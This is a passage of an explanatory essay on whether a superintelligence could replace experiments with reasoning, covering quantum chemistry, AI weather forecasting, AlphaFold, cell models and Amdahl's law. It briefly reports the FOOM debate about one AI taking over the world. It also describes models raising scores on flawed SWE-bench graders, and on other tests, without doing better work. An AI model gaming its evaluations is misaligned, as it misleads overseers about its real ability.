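They suspect that the human brain is partly like this. Single neurons behave chaotically under some conditions, which might make some human behaviour impossible for any machine to predict and make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainties into different decisions.

### The size of a quantum calculation

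With molecules, the calculation can be too large to carry out at all. The simplest quantum particle has two levels, such as an electron whose spin points up or down. Its state takes two numbers, one for each level. Two such particles have four combinations of levels, and their joint state takes four numbers. Each further particle doubles the count, so an exact state of 50 particles takes

2^50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 numbers,

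or about 18 petabytes at 16 bytes each. For 300 particles, there would be more numbers than atoms in the observable universe. A large, reliable quantum computer would avoid the storage problem, because 50 of its own two-level parts could hold the state directly. Ordinary computers need approximations.

The most widely used method is *density functional theory*. It replaces the full quantum state with the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes far fewer numbers to describe. A theorem from 1964 shows that the density determines the lowest energy, but nobody knows the exact formula, so chemists use approximate ones. These work well for many ordinary molecules and solids, but are unreliable where electrons affect each other strongly, as in breaking bonds, some metal-containing enzymes, and high-temperature superconductors.

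A more accurate method, *coupled cluster*, adds corrections for electrons that move in pairs and threes. The computation its standard version needs grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 128. For whole proteins, researchers usually treat atoms as balls on springs and fit the springs' stiffness to measurements and smaller quantum calculations. The usual versions of this method cannot describe reactions that break bonds. They also advance in steps of about two femtoseconds, so simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps, which must run one after another.

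The remaining errors matter because how strongly molecules bind depends exponentially on energy. At body temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in the binding energy makes a drug appear to bind ten times too strongly or too weakly. For comparison, the total electronic energy of water is about 48,000 kilocalories per mole. Most of the error cancels when a chemist subtracts the energies of two similar arrangements, but how much remains is hard to predict. A superintelligence might well invent better approximations, but to find out where they fail, it would need either measurements or exact calculations, which are feasible only for small systems.

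### Weather models that learned from the archive

Weather forecasting allows a direct comparison between calculating from known laws and learning from old observations. Physics-based models solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers, while AI weather models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather. In the last two hurricane seasons, the best AI models did better than the physics-based ones.

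Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reported preliminary figures for 13 storms. Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts misplaced the storm by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main US physics model. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, cites an analysis in which DeepMind's model predicted both the path and the strength of storms better than every other computer model over the whole season. About three days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, the model also gave forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly.

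According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana in October 2026. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, which it did. One storm is little evidence, but Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that in tests on the storms of 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model's training data included nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric records and the histories of nearly 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute from data on a 28-kilometre grid, which is far coarser than specialists had thought necessary for predicting a storm's strength.

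An old estimate put the records needed to forecast the weather from data alone at 10^30 years. It assumed that forecasters would look for a past day that closely resembled today and copy what happened next. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of neural networks trained on only 40 years of data partly to better learning methods and partly to the coarseness of the data. The records leave out the small, fast motions whose errors grow quickest. A network trained on these records learns the average effect of those motions on large weather systems, but has no small-scale errors to amplify.

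They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on everything at the finest time step behaved more like the real system, but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on coarse records of the slow ones. They found a similar pattern in the AI weather model Pangu-Weather. The version that advances a day at a time made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the hourly version for only 2.0. The hourly version also has to run 24 times as many steps, which gives its mistakes more chances to build up, so the coarseness of the data may not explain the whole difference.

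This is good evidence for the thinking-first side's claim that old records contain more than people have extracted from them. But it counts against the idea of deducing everything from the laws, because the programs that used the equations did worse than one that learned from observations. The weather archive is also unusual. Weather services have measured the whole planet every day for decades, and nobody has a comparable record of the inside of a tumour.

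Learned models still depend on measurement and on physics-based models. Each forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere, which satellites, aircraft and ground stations have to measure repeatedly. Physics-based models helped produce the archive by filling the gaps between old measurements. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that physics-based models are still better at forecasting record-breaking extremes, for which the archive has no close precedent.

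Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, suggest that the two-week limit may be wrong. They took GraphCast, another DeepMind model, and used the gradient of its forecast error to adjust the starting weather step by step, without changing the network. With the best starting states they found, forecasts for 2020 had 86 percent less error at ten days and kept some skill for 33 days.

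But Vonich and Hakim found those states by using the weather that followed, which no forecaster has in advance. Some of the adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer AI models and found that they also struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of very small errors. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not just another simulation, so small-scale errors may matter less to large weather systems than Lorenz thought. If they are right, better measurements and calculation could improve forecasts more than Palmer's sum allows, but a forecaster would still need a way to find the right starting state in time.

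### Molecular machines without trial

These limits all matter to a long-running argument about whether a superintelligence could, by thought alone, design molecular machines that work the first time anyone builds them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this plausible. titotal has argued that simulation would not be enough, because exact quantum calculations are impossible for structures of a useful size and approximate ones need checking against experiments. Another sceptic added that engineers build reliable devices from unpredictable materials, but that learning how takes a lot of experimentation, at least for something like a transistor.

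The sceptics' case rests on how errors add up. Suppose a design has 1,000 parts, and a simulation has a 99 percent chance of being right about each, independently of the others. The chance that it is right about all of them is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004.

One critic of the sceptics answered that a superintelligence would not have to predict every molecule, because it could choose from an enormous number of designs and use only parts whose behaviour it could predict well. By the same formula, if careful selection raised the figure for each part from 99 to 99.99 percent, the chance that the whole design works would be about 90 percent. The dispute therefore depends on whether parts that predictable exist and whether they are enough to build anything useful, and neither side has settled either question.

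The critic also suggested trying several designs in parallel. If each has a 0.00004 chance of working, it would take about 16,000 independent designs to have even odds that at least one works. Building them would mean running 16,000 experiments, although these could run side by side. The designs would probably not be independent. If they all came from a simulation that models a certain bond incorrectly, every design with that bond would fail.

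Searching harder can even make the simulation's errors worse, just as trying more theories makes a lucky fit more likely. Suppose a million designs are equally good, and the simulation's score for each is off by a random amount, typically one unit. The design with the highest score will look almost five units better than it is. A careful designer would look for designs that score well under several approximations, or that would still work if the simulation were somewhat wrong. This protects against errors that the approximations do not share.

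Existing technology offers evidence for both sides. Programs now predict the shapes of many proteins well, but they learned from shapes that people had measured. The space probes that Yudkowsky and Soares mention often work on the first launch, but engineers first test nearly every component on the ground. The critic compared the sceptics to someone in the 1500s declaring that nobody could ever learn what the Sun is made of, because nobody could go there for a sample. Astronomers later worked it out from sunlight, though they first had to learn in the laboratory which colours each element absorbs.

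The critic was less confident than this comparison suggests. He would not bet either way at even odds on whether a superintelligence would produce such machines without first running experiments, though he leaned towards yes if he had to choose. He also pointed out that a plan could include experiments, with each result determining the next step. That would remove the delay of sending results back to the designer, but each test would still take as long as the chemistry does.

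## Knowledge that no short theory contains

Even a perfect simulation of a cancer patient would have to start from the patient's genes, the tumour's mutations and any drugs already taken. The laws of physics allow an enormous number of genomes, so nobody can derive a particular person's genome from those laws. Facts like these, which the laws allow but do not determine, are called *contingent facts*.

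The shortest description of a large set of observations therefore has three parts:

total length = laws + contingent facts + noise.

Contingent facts are worth storing because they help predict other things. The sequence of a gene, for example, predicts a protein that billions of cells will make. The remaining detail, such as the exact motion of each water molecule in a cell, is noise, and recording it helps predict almost nothing else.

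### The arithmetic for one human being

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four chemical bases, so it takes two bits:

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.2 × 10^9 bits ≈ 775 megabytes.

The human genome is nearly 400,000 times as long as Hutter's 2-kilobyte guess for the laws of physics. Specialised compression programs shrink it by only about a fifth. Much of it may do nothing useful, but a 2014 study estimated that natural selection preserves about 8.2 percent of it, which is still 64 megabytes.

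| Part of the description | Example | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | the standard model and gravity (Hutter's guess) | 2 kilobytes |
| Contingent facts | one person's genome, uncompressed | 775 megabytes |
| Contingent facts | the connections in one brain, at one bit each | 12 terabytes |
| Noise | the state of every molecule in a gram of water | 5 × 10^22 bytes |

The figure for the brain assumes 10^14 connections. The genome is far too short to list them, so the wiring must also depend on general rules of growth, chance and experience.

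Some facts take a lot of data to learn, even when the laws behind them are short. A machine that knew only physics would need at least several billion bits of relevant observations to learn one genome. Better reasoning could not lower that number, because a genome with different letters would obey the same laws.

Knowing other facts does reduce the amount of information needed to describe a genome. People's genomes are so alike that in 2009 researchers compressed James Watson's to about 4 megabytes by storing only its differences from a standard genome.

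Some contingent facts can be collected quickly. Sequencing the first human genome took 13 years and about $3 billion, but a laboratory can now sequence one in about a day for several hundred dollars. Finding out what the genes do is harder, because researchers usually have to change them and see what happens.

Few tasks need all of these facts. Someone designing a drug to block one protein may need only a few thousand letters of the genome, along with some facts about the rest of the body. How much a superintelligence can do with short laws depends on how many of these facts each task requires.

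### Hanson and Yudkowsky on insight and detail

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a similar question in late 2008, while debating whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world before anyone could respond. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts. Much of the argument was about whether a capable mind depends mostly on its *architecture*, the way it learns and reasons, or on its *content*, which includes facts and a sense of which patterns to look for.

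Hanson's example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who understood in the 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but its tools did not make it radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought a tool needs "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

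He thought the same was true of minds. He called it pure fantasy that someone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and said nobody could build a working cell or a developed economy that way either. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand.

Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, which is different from already knowing them. He thought this ability came mostly from architecture, and that architecture was mostly deep insights. He pointed out that a human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and that building one does not seem to take a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's. He also thought that human scientists waste so much effort on false leads and cherished bad ideas that removing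 the waste would speed up their thinking at least a thousandfold.

Hanson was unpersuaded. He wrote that someone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car, and that flaws in the human brain are no evidence of how much of a mind's ability comes from architecture and how much from content.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less than these statements suggest. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby was an example of raw data entering the right architecture. Hanson agreed that babies get raw data, but said they also inherit a lot of information about which patterns to expect, and that parents direct babies' attention to useful ones. Yudkowsky said he imagined an AI in much the same way, though with less built in at the start. He thought a few programmers acting as teachers, and later a huge pool of electronic data, would be enough, and he never claimed that a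 machine could do without data.

Hanson had suggested a test ten years earlier, in an email that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in his reply. If half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else.

Language models come surprisingly close to passing half of this test. The general method is short, but applying it to the human record produces an enormous result. A well-known teaching version of GPT takes about 300 lines of code for the model and another 300 for the training. The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in 2024, contains 405 billion numbers learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. At two bytes each, those numbers take up about 810 gigabytes.

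Hanson was therefore right that a capable machine would need to inherit a great deal from people, though Yudkowsky was right that it could learn this from a pool of electronic data, without anyone entering it by hand. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recalled Hanson's view as implying that deep learning could not work, because each skill would need its own engineering. The short code also took a lot of detailed work to develop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor through hundreds of small changes.

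A machine can learn from data only if somebody has already collected the relevant facts. Yudkowsky's position is therefore much stronger for a subject like programming, where the written record is huge, than for one where nobody has written down the important facts.

### Reed's argument that most of the data are missing

Tom Reed thinks most work is of the second kind. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that AI systems that automate AI research will not quickly become superintelligent at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at tests without getting much better at the tasks those tests are meant to measure. He warns that he makes some of his claims flippantly.

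He assumes that getting good at most things takes practice. He thinks AI models are good at whatever their makers let them practise, which is why a model could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but lose at tic-tac-toe. He cites the company Mechanize, where an engineer might spend a week building a training task to fix one failure in a leading model.

This is plausible, but it leaves open how much practice at one task helps with another. GPT-6 Astra had not practised on the altered laws in SciGame, yet it predicted them well in nearly every run once it could experiment. Fitting a formula in one invented world is similar to fitting one in another, so this result is weak evidence about whether practice at physics would help anyone run a company.

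Reed's next premise is that AI companies lack the data their models would need for practice. Written advice about a task is usually not a record of anyone doing it. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work itself. For most other tasks, he thinks training on text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, building today's coding models would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

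Reed concludes that better *sample efficiency* would not help, because even a learner that gets a thousand times more from its data learns nothing when it has no data. But existing records have at least some bearing on most tasks. In Reed's example, designers want to know which of several drones would help Ukraine most. Physics, battery tests and reports from earlier battles could all rule out some candidates, leaving fewer to try at the front line. Reed accepts that AI could help design better drones, but doubts that it could do the whole job without hearing from soldiers or watching prototypes crash.

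### Practice in simulation

Reed doubts that simulation could supply the missing practice, partly because a machine could not tell whether it was really improving. He mentions SWE-bench, a test in which models repair software. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accepted. A model trained against such a grader could raise its score without doing more useful work.

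Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a model will always deviate somewhat from its objective, however well people specify it, because its form and data are limited and its training process is imperfect. Their argument does not establish how large the deviation will be. Neil Armstrong practised for the first Moon landing in simulators and in a training craft that imitated lunar gravity, and he landed safely on the first attempt. Engineers could build good simulators because they knew the equations of the craft's motion, but nobody has comparable equations for voters or customers.

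Reed's more fundamental objection comes from economics. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all the knowledge an economy uses, because it is spread among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less of it, though hardly any know why the price rose. The price gives them the information they need. Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises had made the basic point before Hayek.

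Hayek did not think cleverness would solve the problem. *Approaching the Singularity Behind the Veil of Incomputability* (2019) opens with his remark that, compared with all the knowledge a civilisation uses, the wisest person can deliberately use hardly more than the most ignorant. Reed goes further and suggests that some of the information does not exist until a product reaches the market. People reveal what they want by choosing, so no simulator, however intelligent, could work out their choices beforehand.

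A superintelligence could collect some local knowledge by asking the people who already have it. A shopkeeper knows which customers pay late, and a machine running as millions of copies could ask millions of shopkeepers, which no planner in 1945 could do. Hayek's comparison between two individuals is therefore of little use for judging such a machine. But people often can't say whether they will like something new until they try it. A machine could predict some of their reactions from earlier choices, but it would have to offer them the product to learn the rest.

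Hayek's argument about markets also doesn't cover all of Reed's examples. Reed doubts that a data centre full of geniuses could manage a Fortune 500 company or cure Alzheimer's disease. The argument applies to the company, but whether a molecule keeps brain cells alive does not depend on anyone's preferences, and a laboratory can find out without selling anything. For medicine, Reed needs Kelly's argument that the biological measurements are missing.

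### Learning on the job

Reed considers the reply that a superintelligence might not need to know everything before it left the data centre, as long as it learned very quickly afterwards. He illustrates his doubts with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but within five minutes of play his plans have almost no connection to what is happening. He expects the same to happen to a superintelligence that has just left the data centre.

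The example shows that planning fails, but not that learning during the game would fail. Reed answers that nobody could develop an excellent learning method without testing it on varied real problems, as evolution did with ours. But people learned calculus and aviation even though evolution never tested them on either. Researchers can also test how quickly a machine learns in invented worlds whose rules it has not seen, as they did with DiscoverPhysics. Nobody knows whether a method that succeeds in those worlds would succeed in a business.

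Even a fast learner would have to wait for some results. Ten games of Twilight Imperium take 120 hours, though a player who learned from every move might need only one or two games. A company that tried its strategies one at a time, judging each by a quarter's profits, would need two and a half years to test ten.

Reed suggests that AI companies could also run parts of the economy themselves, for example by building factories, though that would take time and a lot of money. His argument is a good reason to think that a superintelligence would need contact with the world to do many jobs well, but a weaker reason to think that the contact would have to be as slow and widespread as he expects.

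### The measurements behind AlphaFold

Kelly claims on his blog, The Technium, that reading alone cannot reveal how the body works, and researchers have partly tested this. The best-known test of what a machine can learn from existing biological data is AlphaFold 2, the program DeepMind used to largely solve protein shape prediction in 2020.

AlphaFold's designers trained it on about 170,000 protein shapes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. The archive's managers estimate that measuring one shape costs about $100,000 on average, so replacing them all would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also used huge collections of protein sequences from different species. If two positions in a protein tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein.

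Kelly is right that the program could not have succeeded without decades of measurement. But by 2022 DeepMind had used it to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Measuring them all at the same price per protein would have cost $20 trillion. The predictions vary in quality and reveal little about how proteins move, but they show that a machine can use an archive to work out far more answers than the archive contains.

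A better learner might also have needed a smaller archive. OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, reached nearly the same accuracy early in training with only about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the training data. An archive of that size would have saved most of the $17 billion, but people would still have had to invent the methods for measuring protein shapes.

### Models of cells

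Predicting what a whole cell will do has proved harder. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, researchers switch genes on or off in many cells and measure how active all the other genes become. Several groups have trained neural networks on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of these experiments without running them.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven of these networks with very simple rules. In one test, the data came from cells in which researchers had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks had to predict the effect of pairs they had not seen. The rival rule just added the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale:

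effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B.

If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and turning up gene B quadruples it, the rule predicts that turning up both will multiply it by eight. Every network made substantially larger errors than this rule did.

The rule cannot predict *interactions*, cases where two genes together have an unexpected effect. Interactions made up 5,035 of the 124,000 measurements, or about 4 percent. No network was better at finding them than a rule that always predicted no change. In a separate test on single genes missing from the training data, no network consistently beat a simple linear formula or the average of the effects in the training data.

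Training on experiments helped more than training on passive observations. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that a linear model did best when it had first been trained on data from another cell line in which researchers had altered the genes. Training on large collections of unaltered cells helped only slightly. We would expect this from the theorems about cause and effect, but the study covered only four data sets, all from cancer cells.

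Other groups found much the same. At the drug company Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the best deep learning methods with a simple baseline in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods on ten data sets.

Whether simple linear models or deep learning models rank higher depends on the measure used. According to *VCBench* (2026), a simple linear model can match the overall pattern of gene activity while making large errors about which genes respond, and deep learning does better on some measures that focus on those responses. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, describes the question as unsettled and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use.

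### Two public contests

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, set up a public contest to compare the models. For the first contest, it measured about 300,000 human stem cells after turning down 300 different genes. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 1,200 teams submitted results. Almost all the models had a larger average error than a rule that predicted the average cell, but they made clear progress at telling apart the effects of different genes. The winning team combined deep learning with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data.

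Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes the success of a much simpler entry. The company thinks the contest showed that models with relevant data can sometimes predict an effect almost as well as repeating the experiment would. But it also thinks the contest was too easy, and that gene activity is only a rough sign of a cell's state.

The next contest was more relevant to Kelly's claim. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that the models had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six cell lines for which they had no data from such experiments. For these lines, they received only measurements of the unaltered cells and a list of genes. Many cells of medical interest, such as rare ones or those that will not grow outside the body, are hard or impossible to experiment on, so biologists would like to predict their responses from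 experiments on other cells.

Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won in November 2026. It credited a new algorithm and its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines. In its announcement, Illumina compared the model with the other entries and with Arc's measurements, but not with a simple rule. The win suggests that a machine can apply results to unfamiliar cells, provided it starts with a very large number of experiments.

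The biologists trying to build such models think they need many more measurements. Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, expects an accurate model of the cell to take orders of magnitude more data than exist today. Governments, AI companies and others committed $1.8 billion in money, data and computing to the problem in October 2026, according to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026). Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs were among them, so even the makers of AlphaFold do not expect the existing records to be enough.

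A superintelligence might learn better than their methods do, though, and need fewer experiments. GenBio AI took a different approach in 2026 with AIDO Cell, which simulates a cell from its DNA up to its overall behaviour. In an early test, the simulation reproduced how the drug imatinib acts on leukaemia cells. Biologists had known how the drug works for more than twenty years, so the result is little evidence that the simulation can predict something new. David Baker, the Nobel laureate who co-founded the company, said that cell biology was not yet solved.

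### Discoveries made by reading

Don Swanson showed in 1986 that reading can sometimes reveal something new about the body. He was an information scientist at the University of Chicago with no medical laboratory. He was interested in Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small arteries in the fingers close up. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients often had thick blood and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, clumped together too easily. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood thinner and reduced clumping. Hardly anyone had cited both groups of papers. Swanson connected the two findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

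In a test published in 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil for twelve weeks and then exposed them to cold. Among patients whose syndrome had no underlying disease, cold no longer caused an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. With so few patients, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of fish oil about one time in eight. The patients on fish oil also withstood the cold longer before an attack began. Patients whose syndrome came from another disease did not benefit.

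In 1988 Swanson used the same method to connect migraine with a lack of magnesium. One trial in 1996 found that attacks became 42 percent less frequent with magnesium and 16 percent less frequent with a placebo, but another trial that year found no benefit.

Language models can search for such connections across far more papers. Google's AI co-scientist, which the company announced in February 2025, uses several copies of a model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, described a similar system called Robin three months later. Scientists tested some of their suggestions:

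| System | Hypothesis | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist | an experimental compound, KIRA6, could treat a form of leukaemia | leukaemia cells in a dish | inhibited the cells at low doses |
| AI co-scientist | drugs that change how cells read their DNA could reduce liver scarring | small pieces of human liver tissue grown in a laboratory | two of the three suggested types worked |
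| AI co-scientist | certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria by using the tails of different viruses | experiments that the scientists had already done but not published | the hypothesis matched their finding |
| Robin | ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, could treat dry macular degeneration, an eye disease | human retinal cells in a dish | the cells absorbed more debris, as healthy ones do |

These results are less impressive than they first appear. One specialist objected that the liver drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. The bacteria team had published part of its answer in 2023, so the system could have found it. None of the experiments involved patients, and most drugs that work in a dish later fail.

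Reading can therefore produce good guesses about the body, which is more than Kelly conceded, but every guess in the table needed an experiment to confirm it. Good guesses reduce the number of failed experiments, as better selection of drug candidates does.

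## How fast experiments could go

Better guesses leave fewer experiments to run, but the remaining ones still take time. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a slow remainder matters. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

In Yudkowsky and Soares's three-hour shopping trip, *p* is 2/3 (the share spent travelling) and *s* is 10 (the car's advantage over the horse):

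*S* = 1 / (1/3 + 2/30) = 2.5.

The trip now takes 1.2 hours. Even with an infinitely fast car, the hour in the shop would remain, so the trip could never be more than three times as fast as it was originally.

The table applies the formula to research, where thinking becomes faster and everything else stays the same.

| Share of today's time that goes on thinking | Gain if thinking is 10 times faster | Gain if thinking is 10,000 times faster |
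|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 99 |

If experiments take up half of research time, a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast speeds up research only slightly more than one that thinks 10 times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, which treats the time spent on experiments as fixed, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect ingenuity to shorten it. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them travelling and one in the shop. If a car cuts the travel to 12 minutes and sending a list ahead cuts the time in the shop to 12 minutes, the trip takes 24 minutes and is 7.5 times as fast.

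### Ways round a slow experiment

If Anyone Builds It lists several ways to reduce the experimental work. The easiest is to find the answer in existing data. In 2017 a neural network found an eighth planet around the star Kepler-90 in measurements a space telescope had made years earlier. This works only if someone has recorded the relevant situation. For example, there are no records of how a newly invented drug affects people after twenty years.

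Sometimes a faster test can stand in for a slow one. A blood test shows within weeks whether an HIV drug is suppressing the virus, and regulators accept this instead of waiting to see which patients develop AIDS. But the faster result may not predict the outcome that matters. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that this would prevent deaths. In a trial that counted deaths, 63 of the 755 patients on either of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Similarly, in ageing research, chemical marks on DNA give a quick estimate of a person's "biological age", but researchers have to wait for people to grow old to find out whether a treatment that lowers this number also lengthens life.

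Many quick, unreliable tests can also replace one slow, reliable one. If each test gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 25 tests is right about 98 percent of the time. But tests that share a flaw are not independent. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects in people but largely not in rats and mice, so a thousand rat tests could all have given the same wrong answer.

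Running tests in parallel doesn't make delayed effects appear sooner. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, mostly in their teens or early twenties. Even a trial with a million mothers could not have shown the danger in people until the first daughters reached that age, though a superintelligence might have predicted it from chemistry or seen it sooner in short-lived animals.

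Better apparatus can speed up a test directly. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a bacterium that makes a whole series of drugs from one order, or one that responds to radio signals from the AI. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?* adds that experiments on very small things can be extremely fast because the distances are short. Diffusion is a good example. The time a molecule takes to drift a distance *x* through water is roughly

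*t* = *x*² / (2*D*),

where *D* is about 10^−9 square metres per second for a small molecule. Drifting a micrometre takes about half a millisecond, and drifting a centimetre takes about 14 hours. This helps with chemistry, but a human cell still takes about a day to divide, however small the dish. The apparatus itself may also take years to build. CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and saw its first collisions in 2009.

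The last suggestion is to skip the test and build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. In 1977, engineers launched a GPS test satellite with a relativistic correction that they could switch on later, because some people doubted that relativity would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares incorrectly describe this as two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. With the correction off for about twenty days, the satellite's clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, close to the 446.5 that the theory predicted, so the engineers switched it on. This design was possible because a switch was easy to add and the two theories called for compatible hardware. If one theory of ageing implies that a drug should raise the level of a protein and another implies that it should lower it, no single drug can do both.

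A superintelligence could also choose goals that are easier to test. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* suggests that it could survey the possible routes to a technology and take the one that needs the least experimentation, even if humans would have chosen a different one. For instance, it might look for a treatment that visibly repairs old tissue within weeks instead of one that prevents damage over decades. This would give it an advantage over human scientists, who usually follow the route they were trained in, but it wouldn't help someone who needs to know the long-term effects.

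### What happened in the Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of intelligent people repeatedly finding and removing bottlenecks. By their account, the planners allowed fifteen years and $3 billion, the project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers used improved methods to map most of the genome in the last two years.

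The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and announced its completion in April 2003, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The laboratories read most of the genome in the roughly 15 months before June 2000, when they announced a draft covering about 90 percent of it. They then spent nearly three years filling gaps and correcting errors.

The project also used another method on the list, which is to run complicated tests whose results take a lot of thought to untangle. Machines of the time could read only several hundred letters of DNA in one go, so the laboratories broke the DNA into random, overlapping fragments, read huge numbers of them in parallel, and used computers to fit them together. Computing replaced much of the slow work of finding where each fragment came from.

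Computing could not replace all of the laboratory work needed to sequence the human genome. Where the same sequence repeats over thousands of letters, DNA fragments from different copies look alike, and computing alone cannot show where they belong. About 8 percent of the genome was still missing in 2003. Researchers published nearly all of the missing sequence in 2022, after engineers had built machines that read tens of thousands of letters at a time.

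The Human Genome Project finished its fifteen-year plan in about thirteen years, only about 1.15 times as fast as planned, but the planners had already counted on better machines. The cost and time of sequencing fell much more sharply afterwards. Sequencing is unusually easy to speed up because fragments can be read in parallel and nobody has to wait for a patient to respond.

### A century of biology in a decade

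Amodei's forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) depends on how much of biology resembles sequencing. He assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and can direct laboratory work. He disagrees with people who regard AI only as a tool for analysing data, because he thinks it would also design experiments and invent new ways to measure things.

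He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year that opens up many others, often a new tool for measuring or changing cells. These discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology, and he thinks more and better researchers could make them at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people often make several, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. He also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could work on many at once.

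Working at ten times today's rate for 5 to 10 years gives his 50 to 100 years of progress. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold overall gain is possible only if unavoidable delays take up less than a tenth of today's time. A hundredfold gain would require less than a hundredth, which is roughly why he doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year. Some things can't be deduced, and learning them takes a certain number of attempts at an experiment or a piece of equipment, each with its own delay. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, although that is also at least a hundredfold gain, because the longer period leaves room for several attempts in a row.

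Clinical trials are the obvious difficulty. Amodei argues that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each half of a trial is

*n* ≈ 16 × *q*(1 − *q*) / *d*²,

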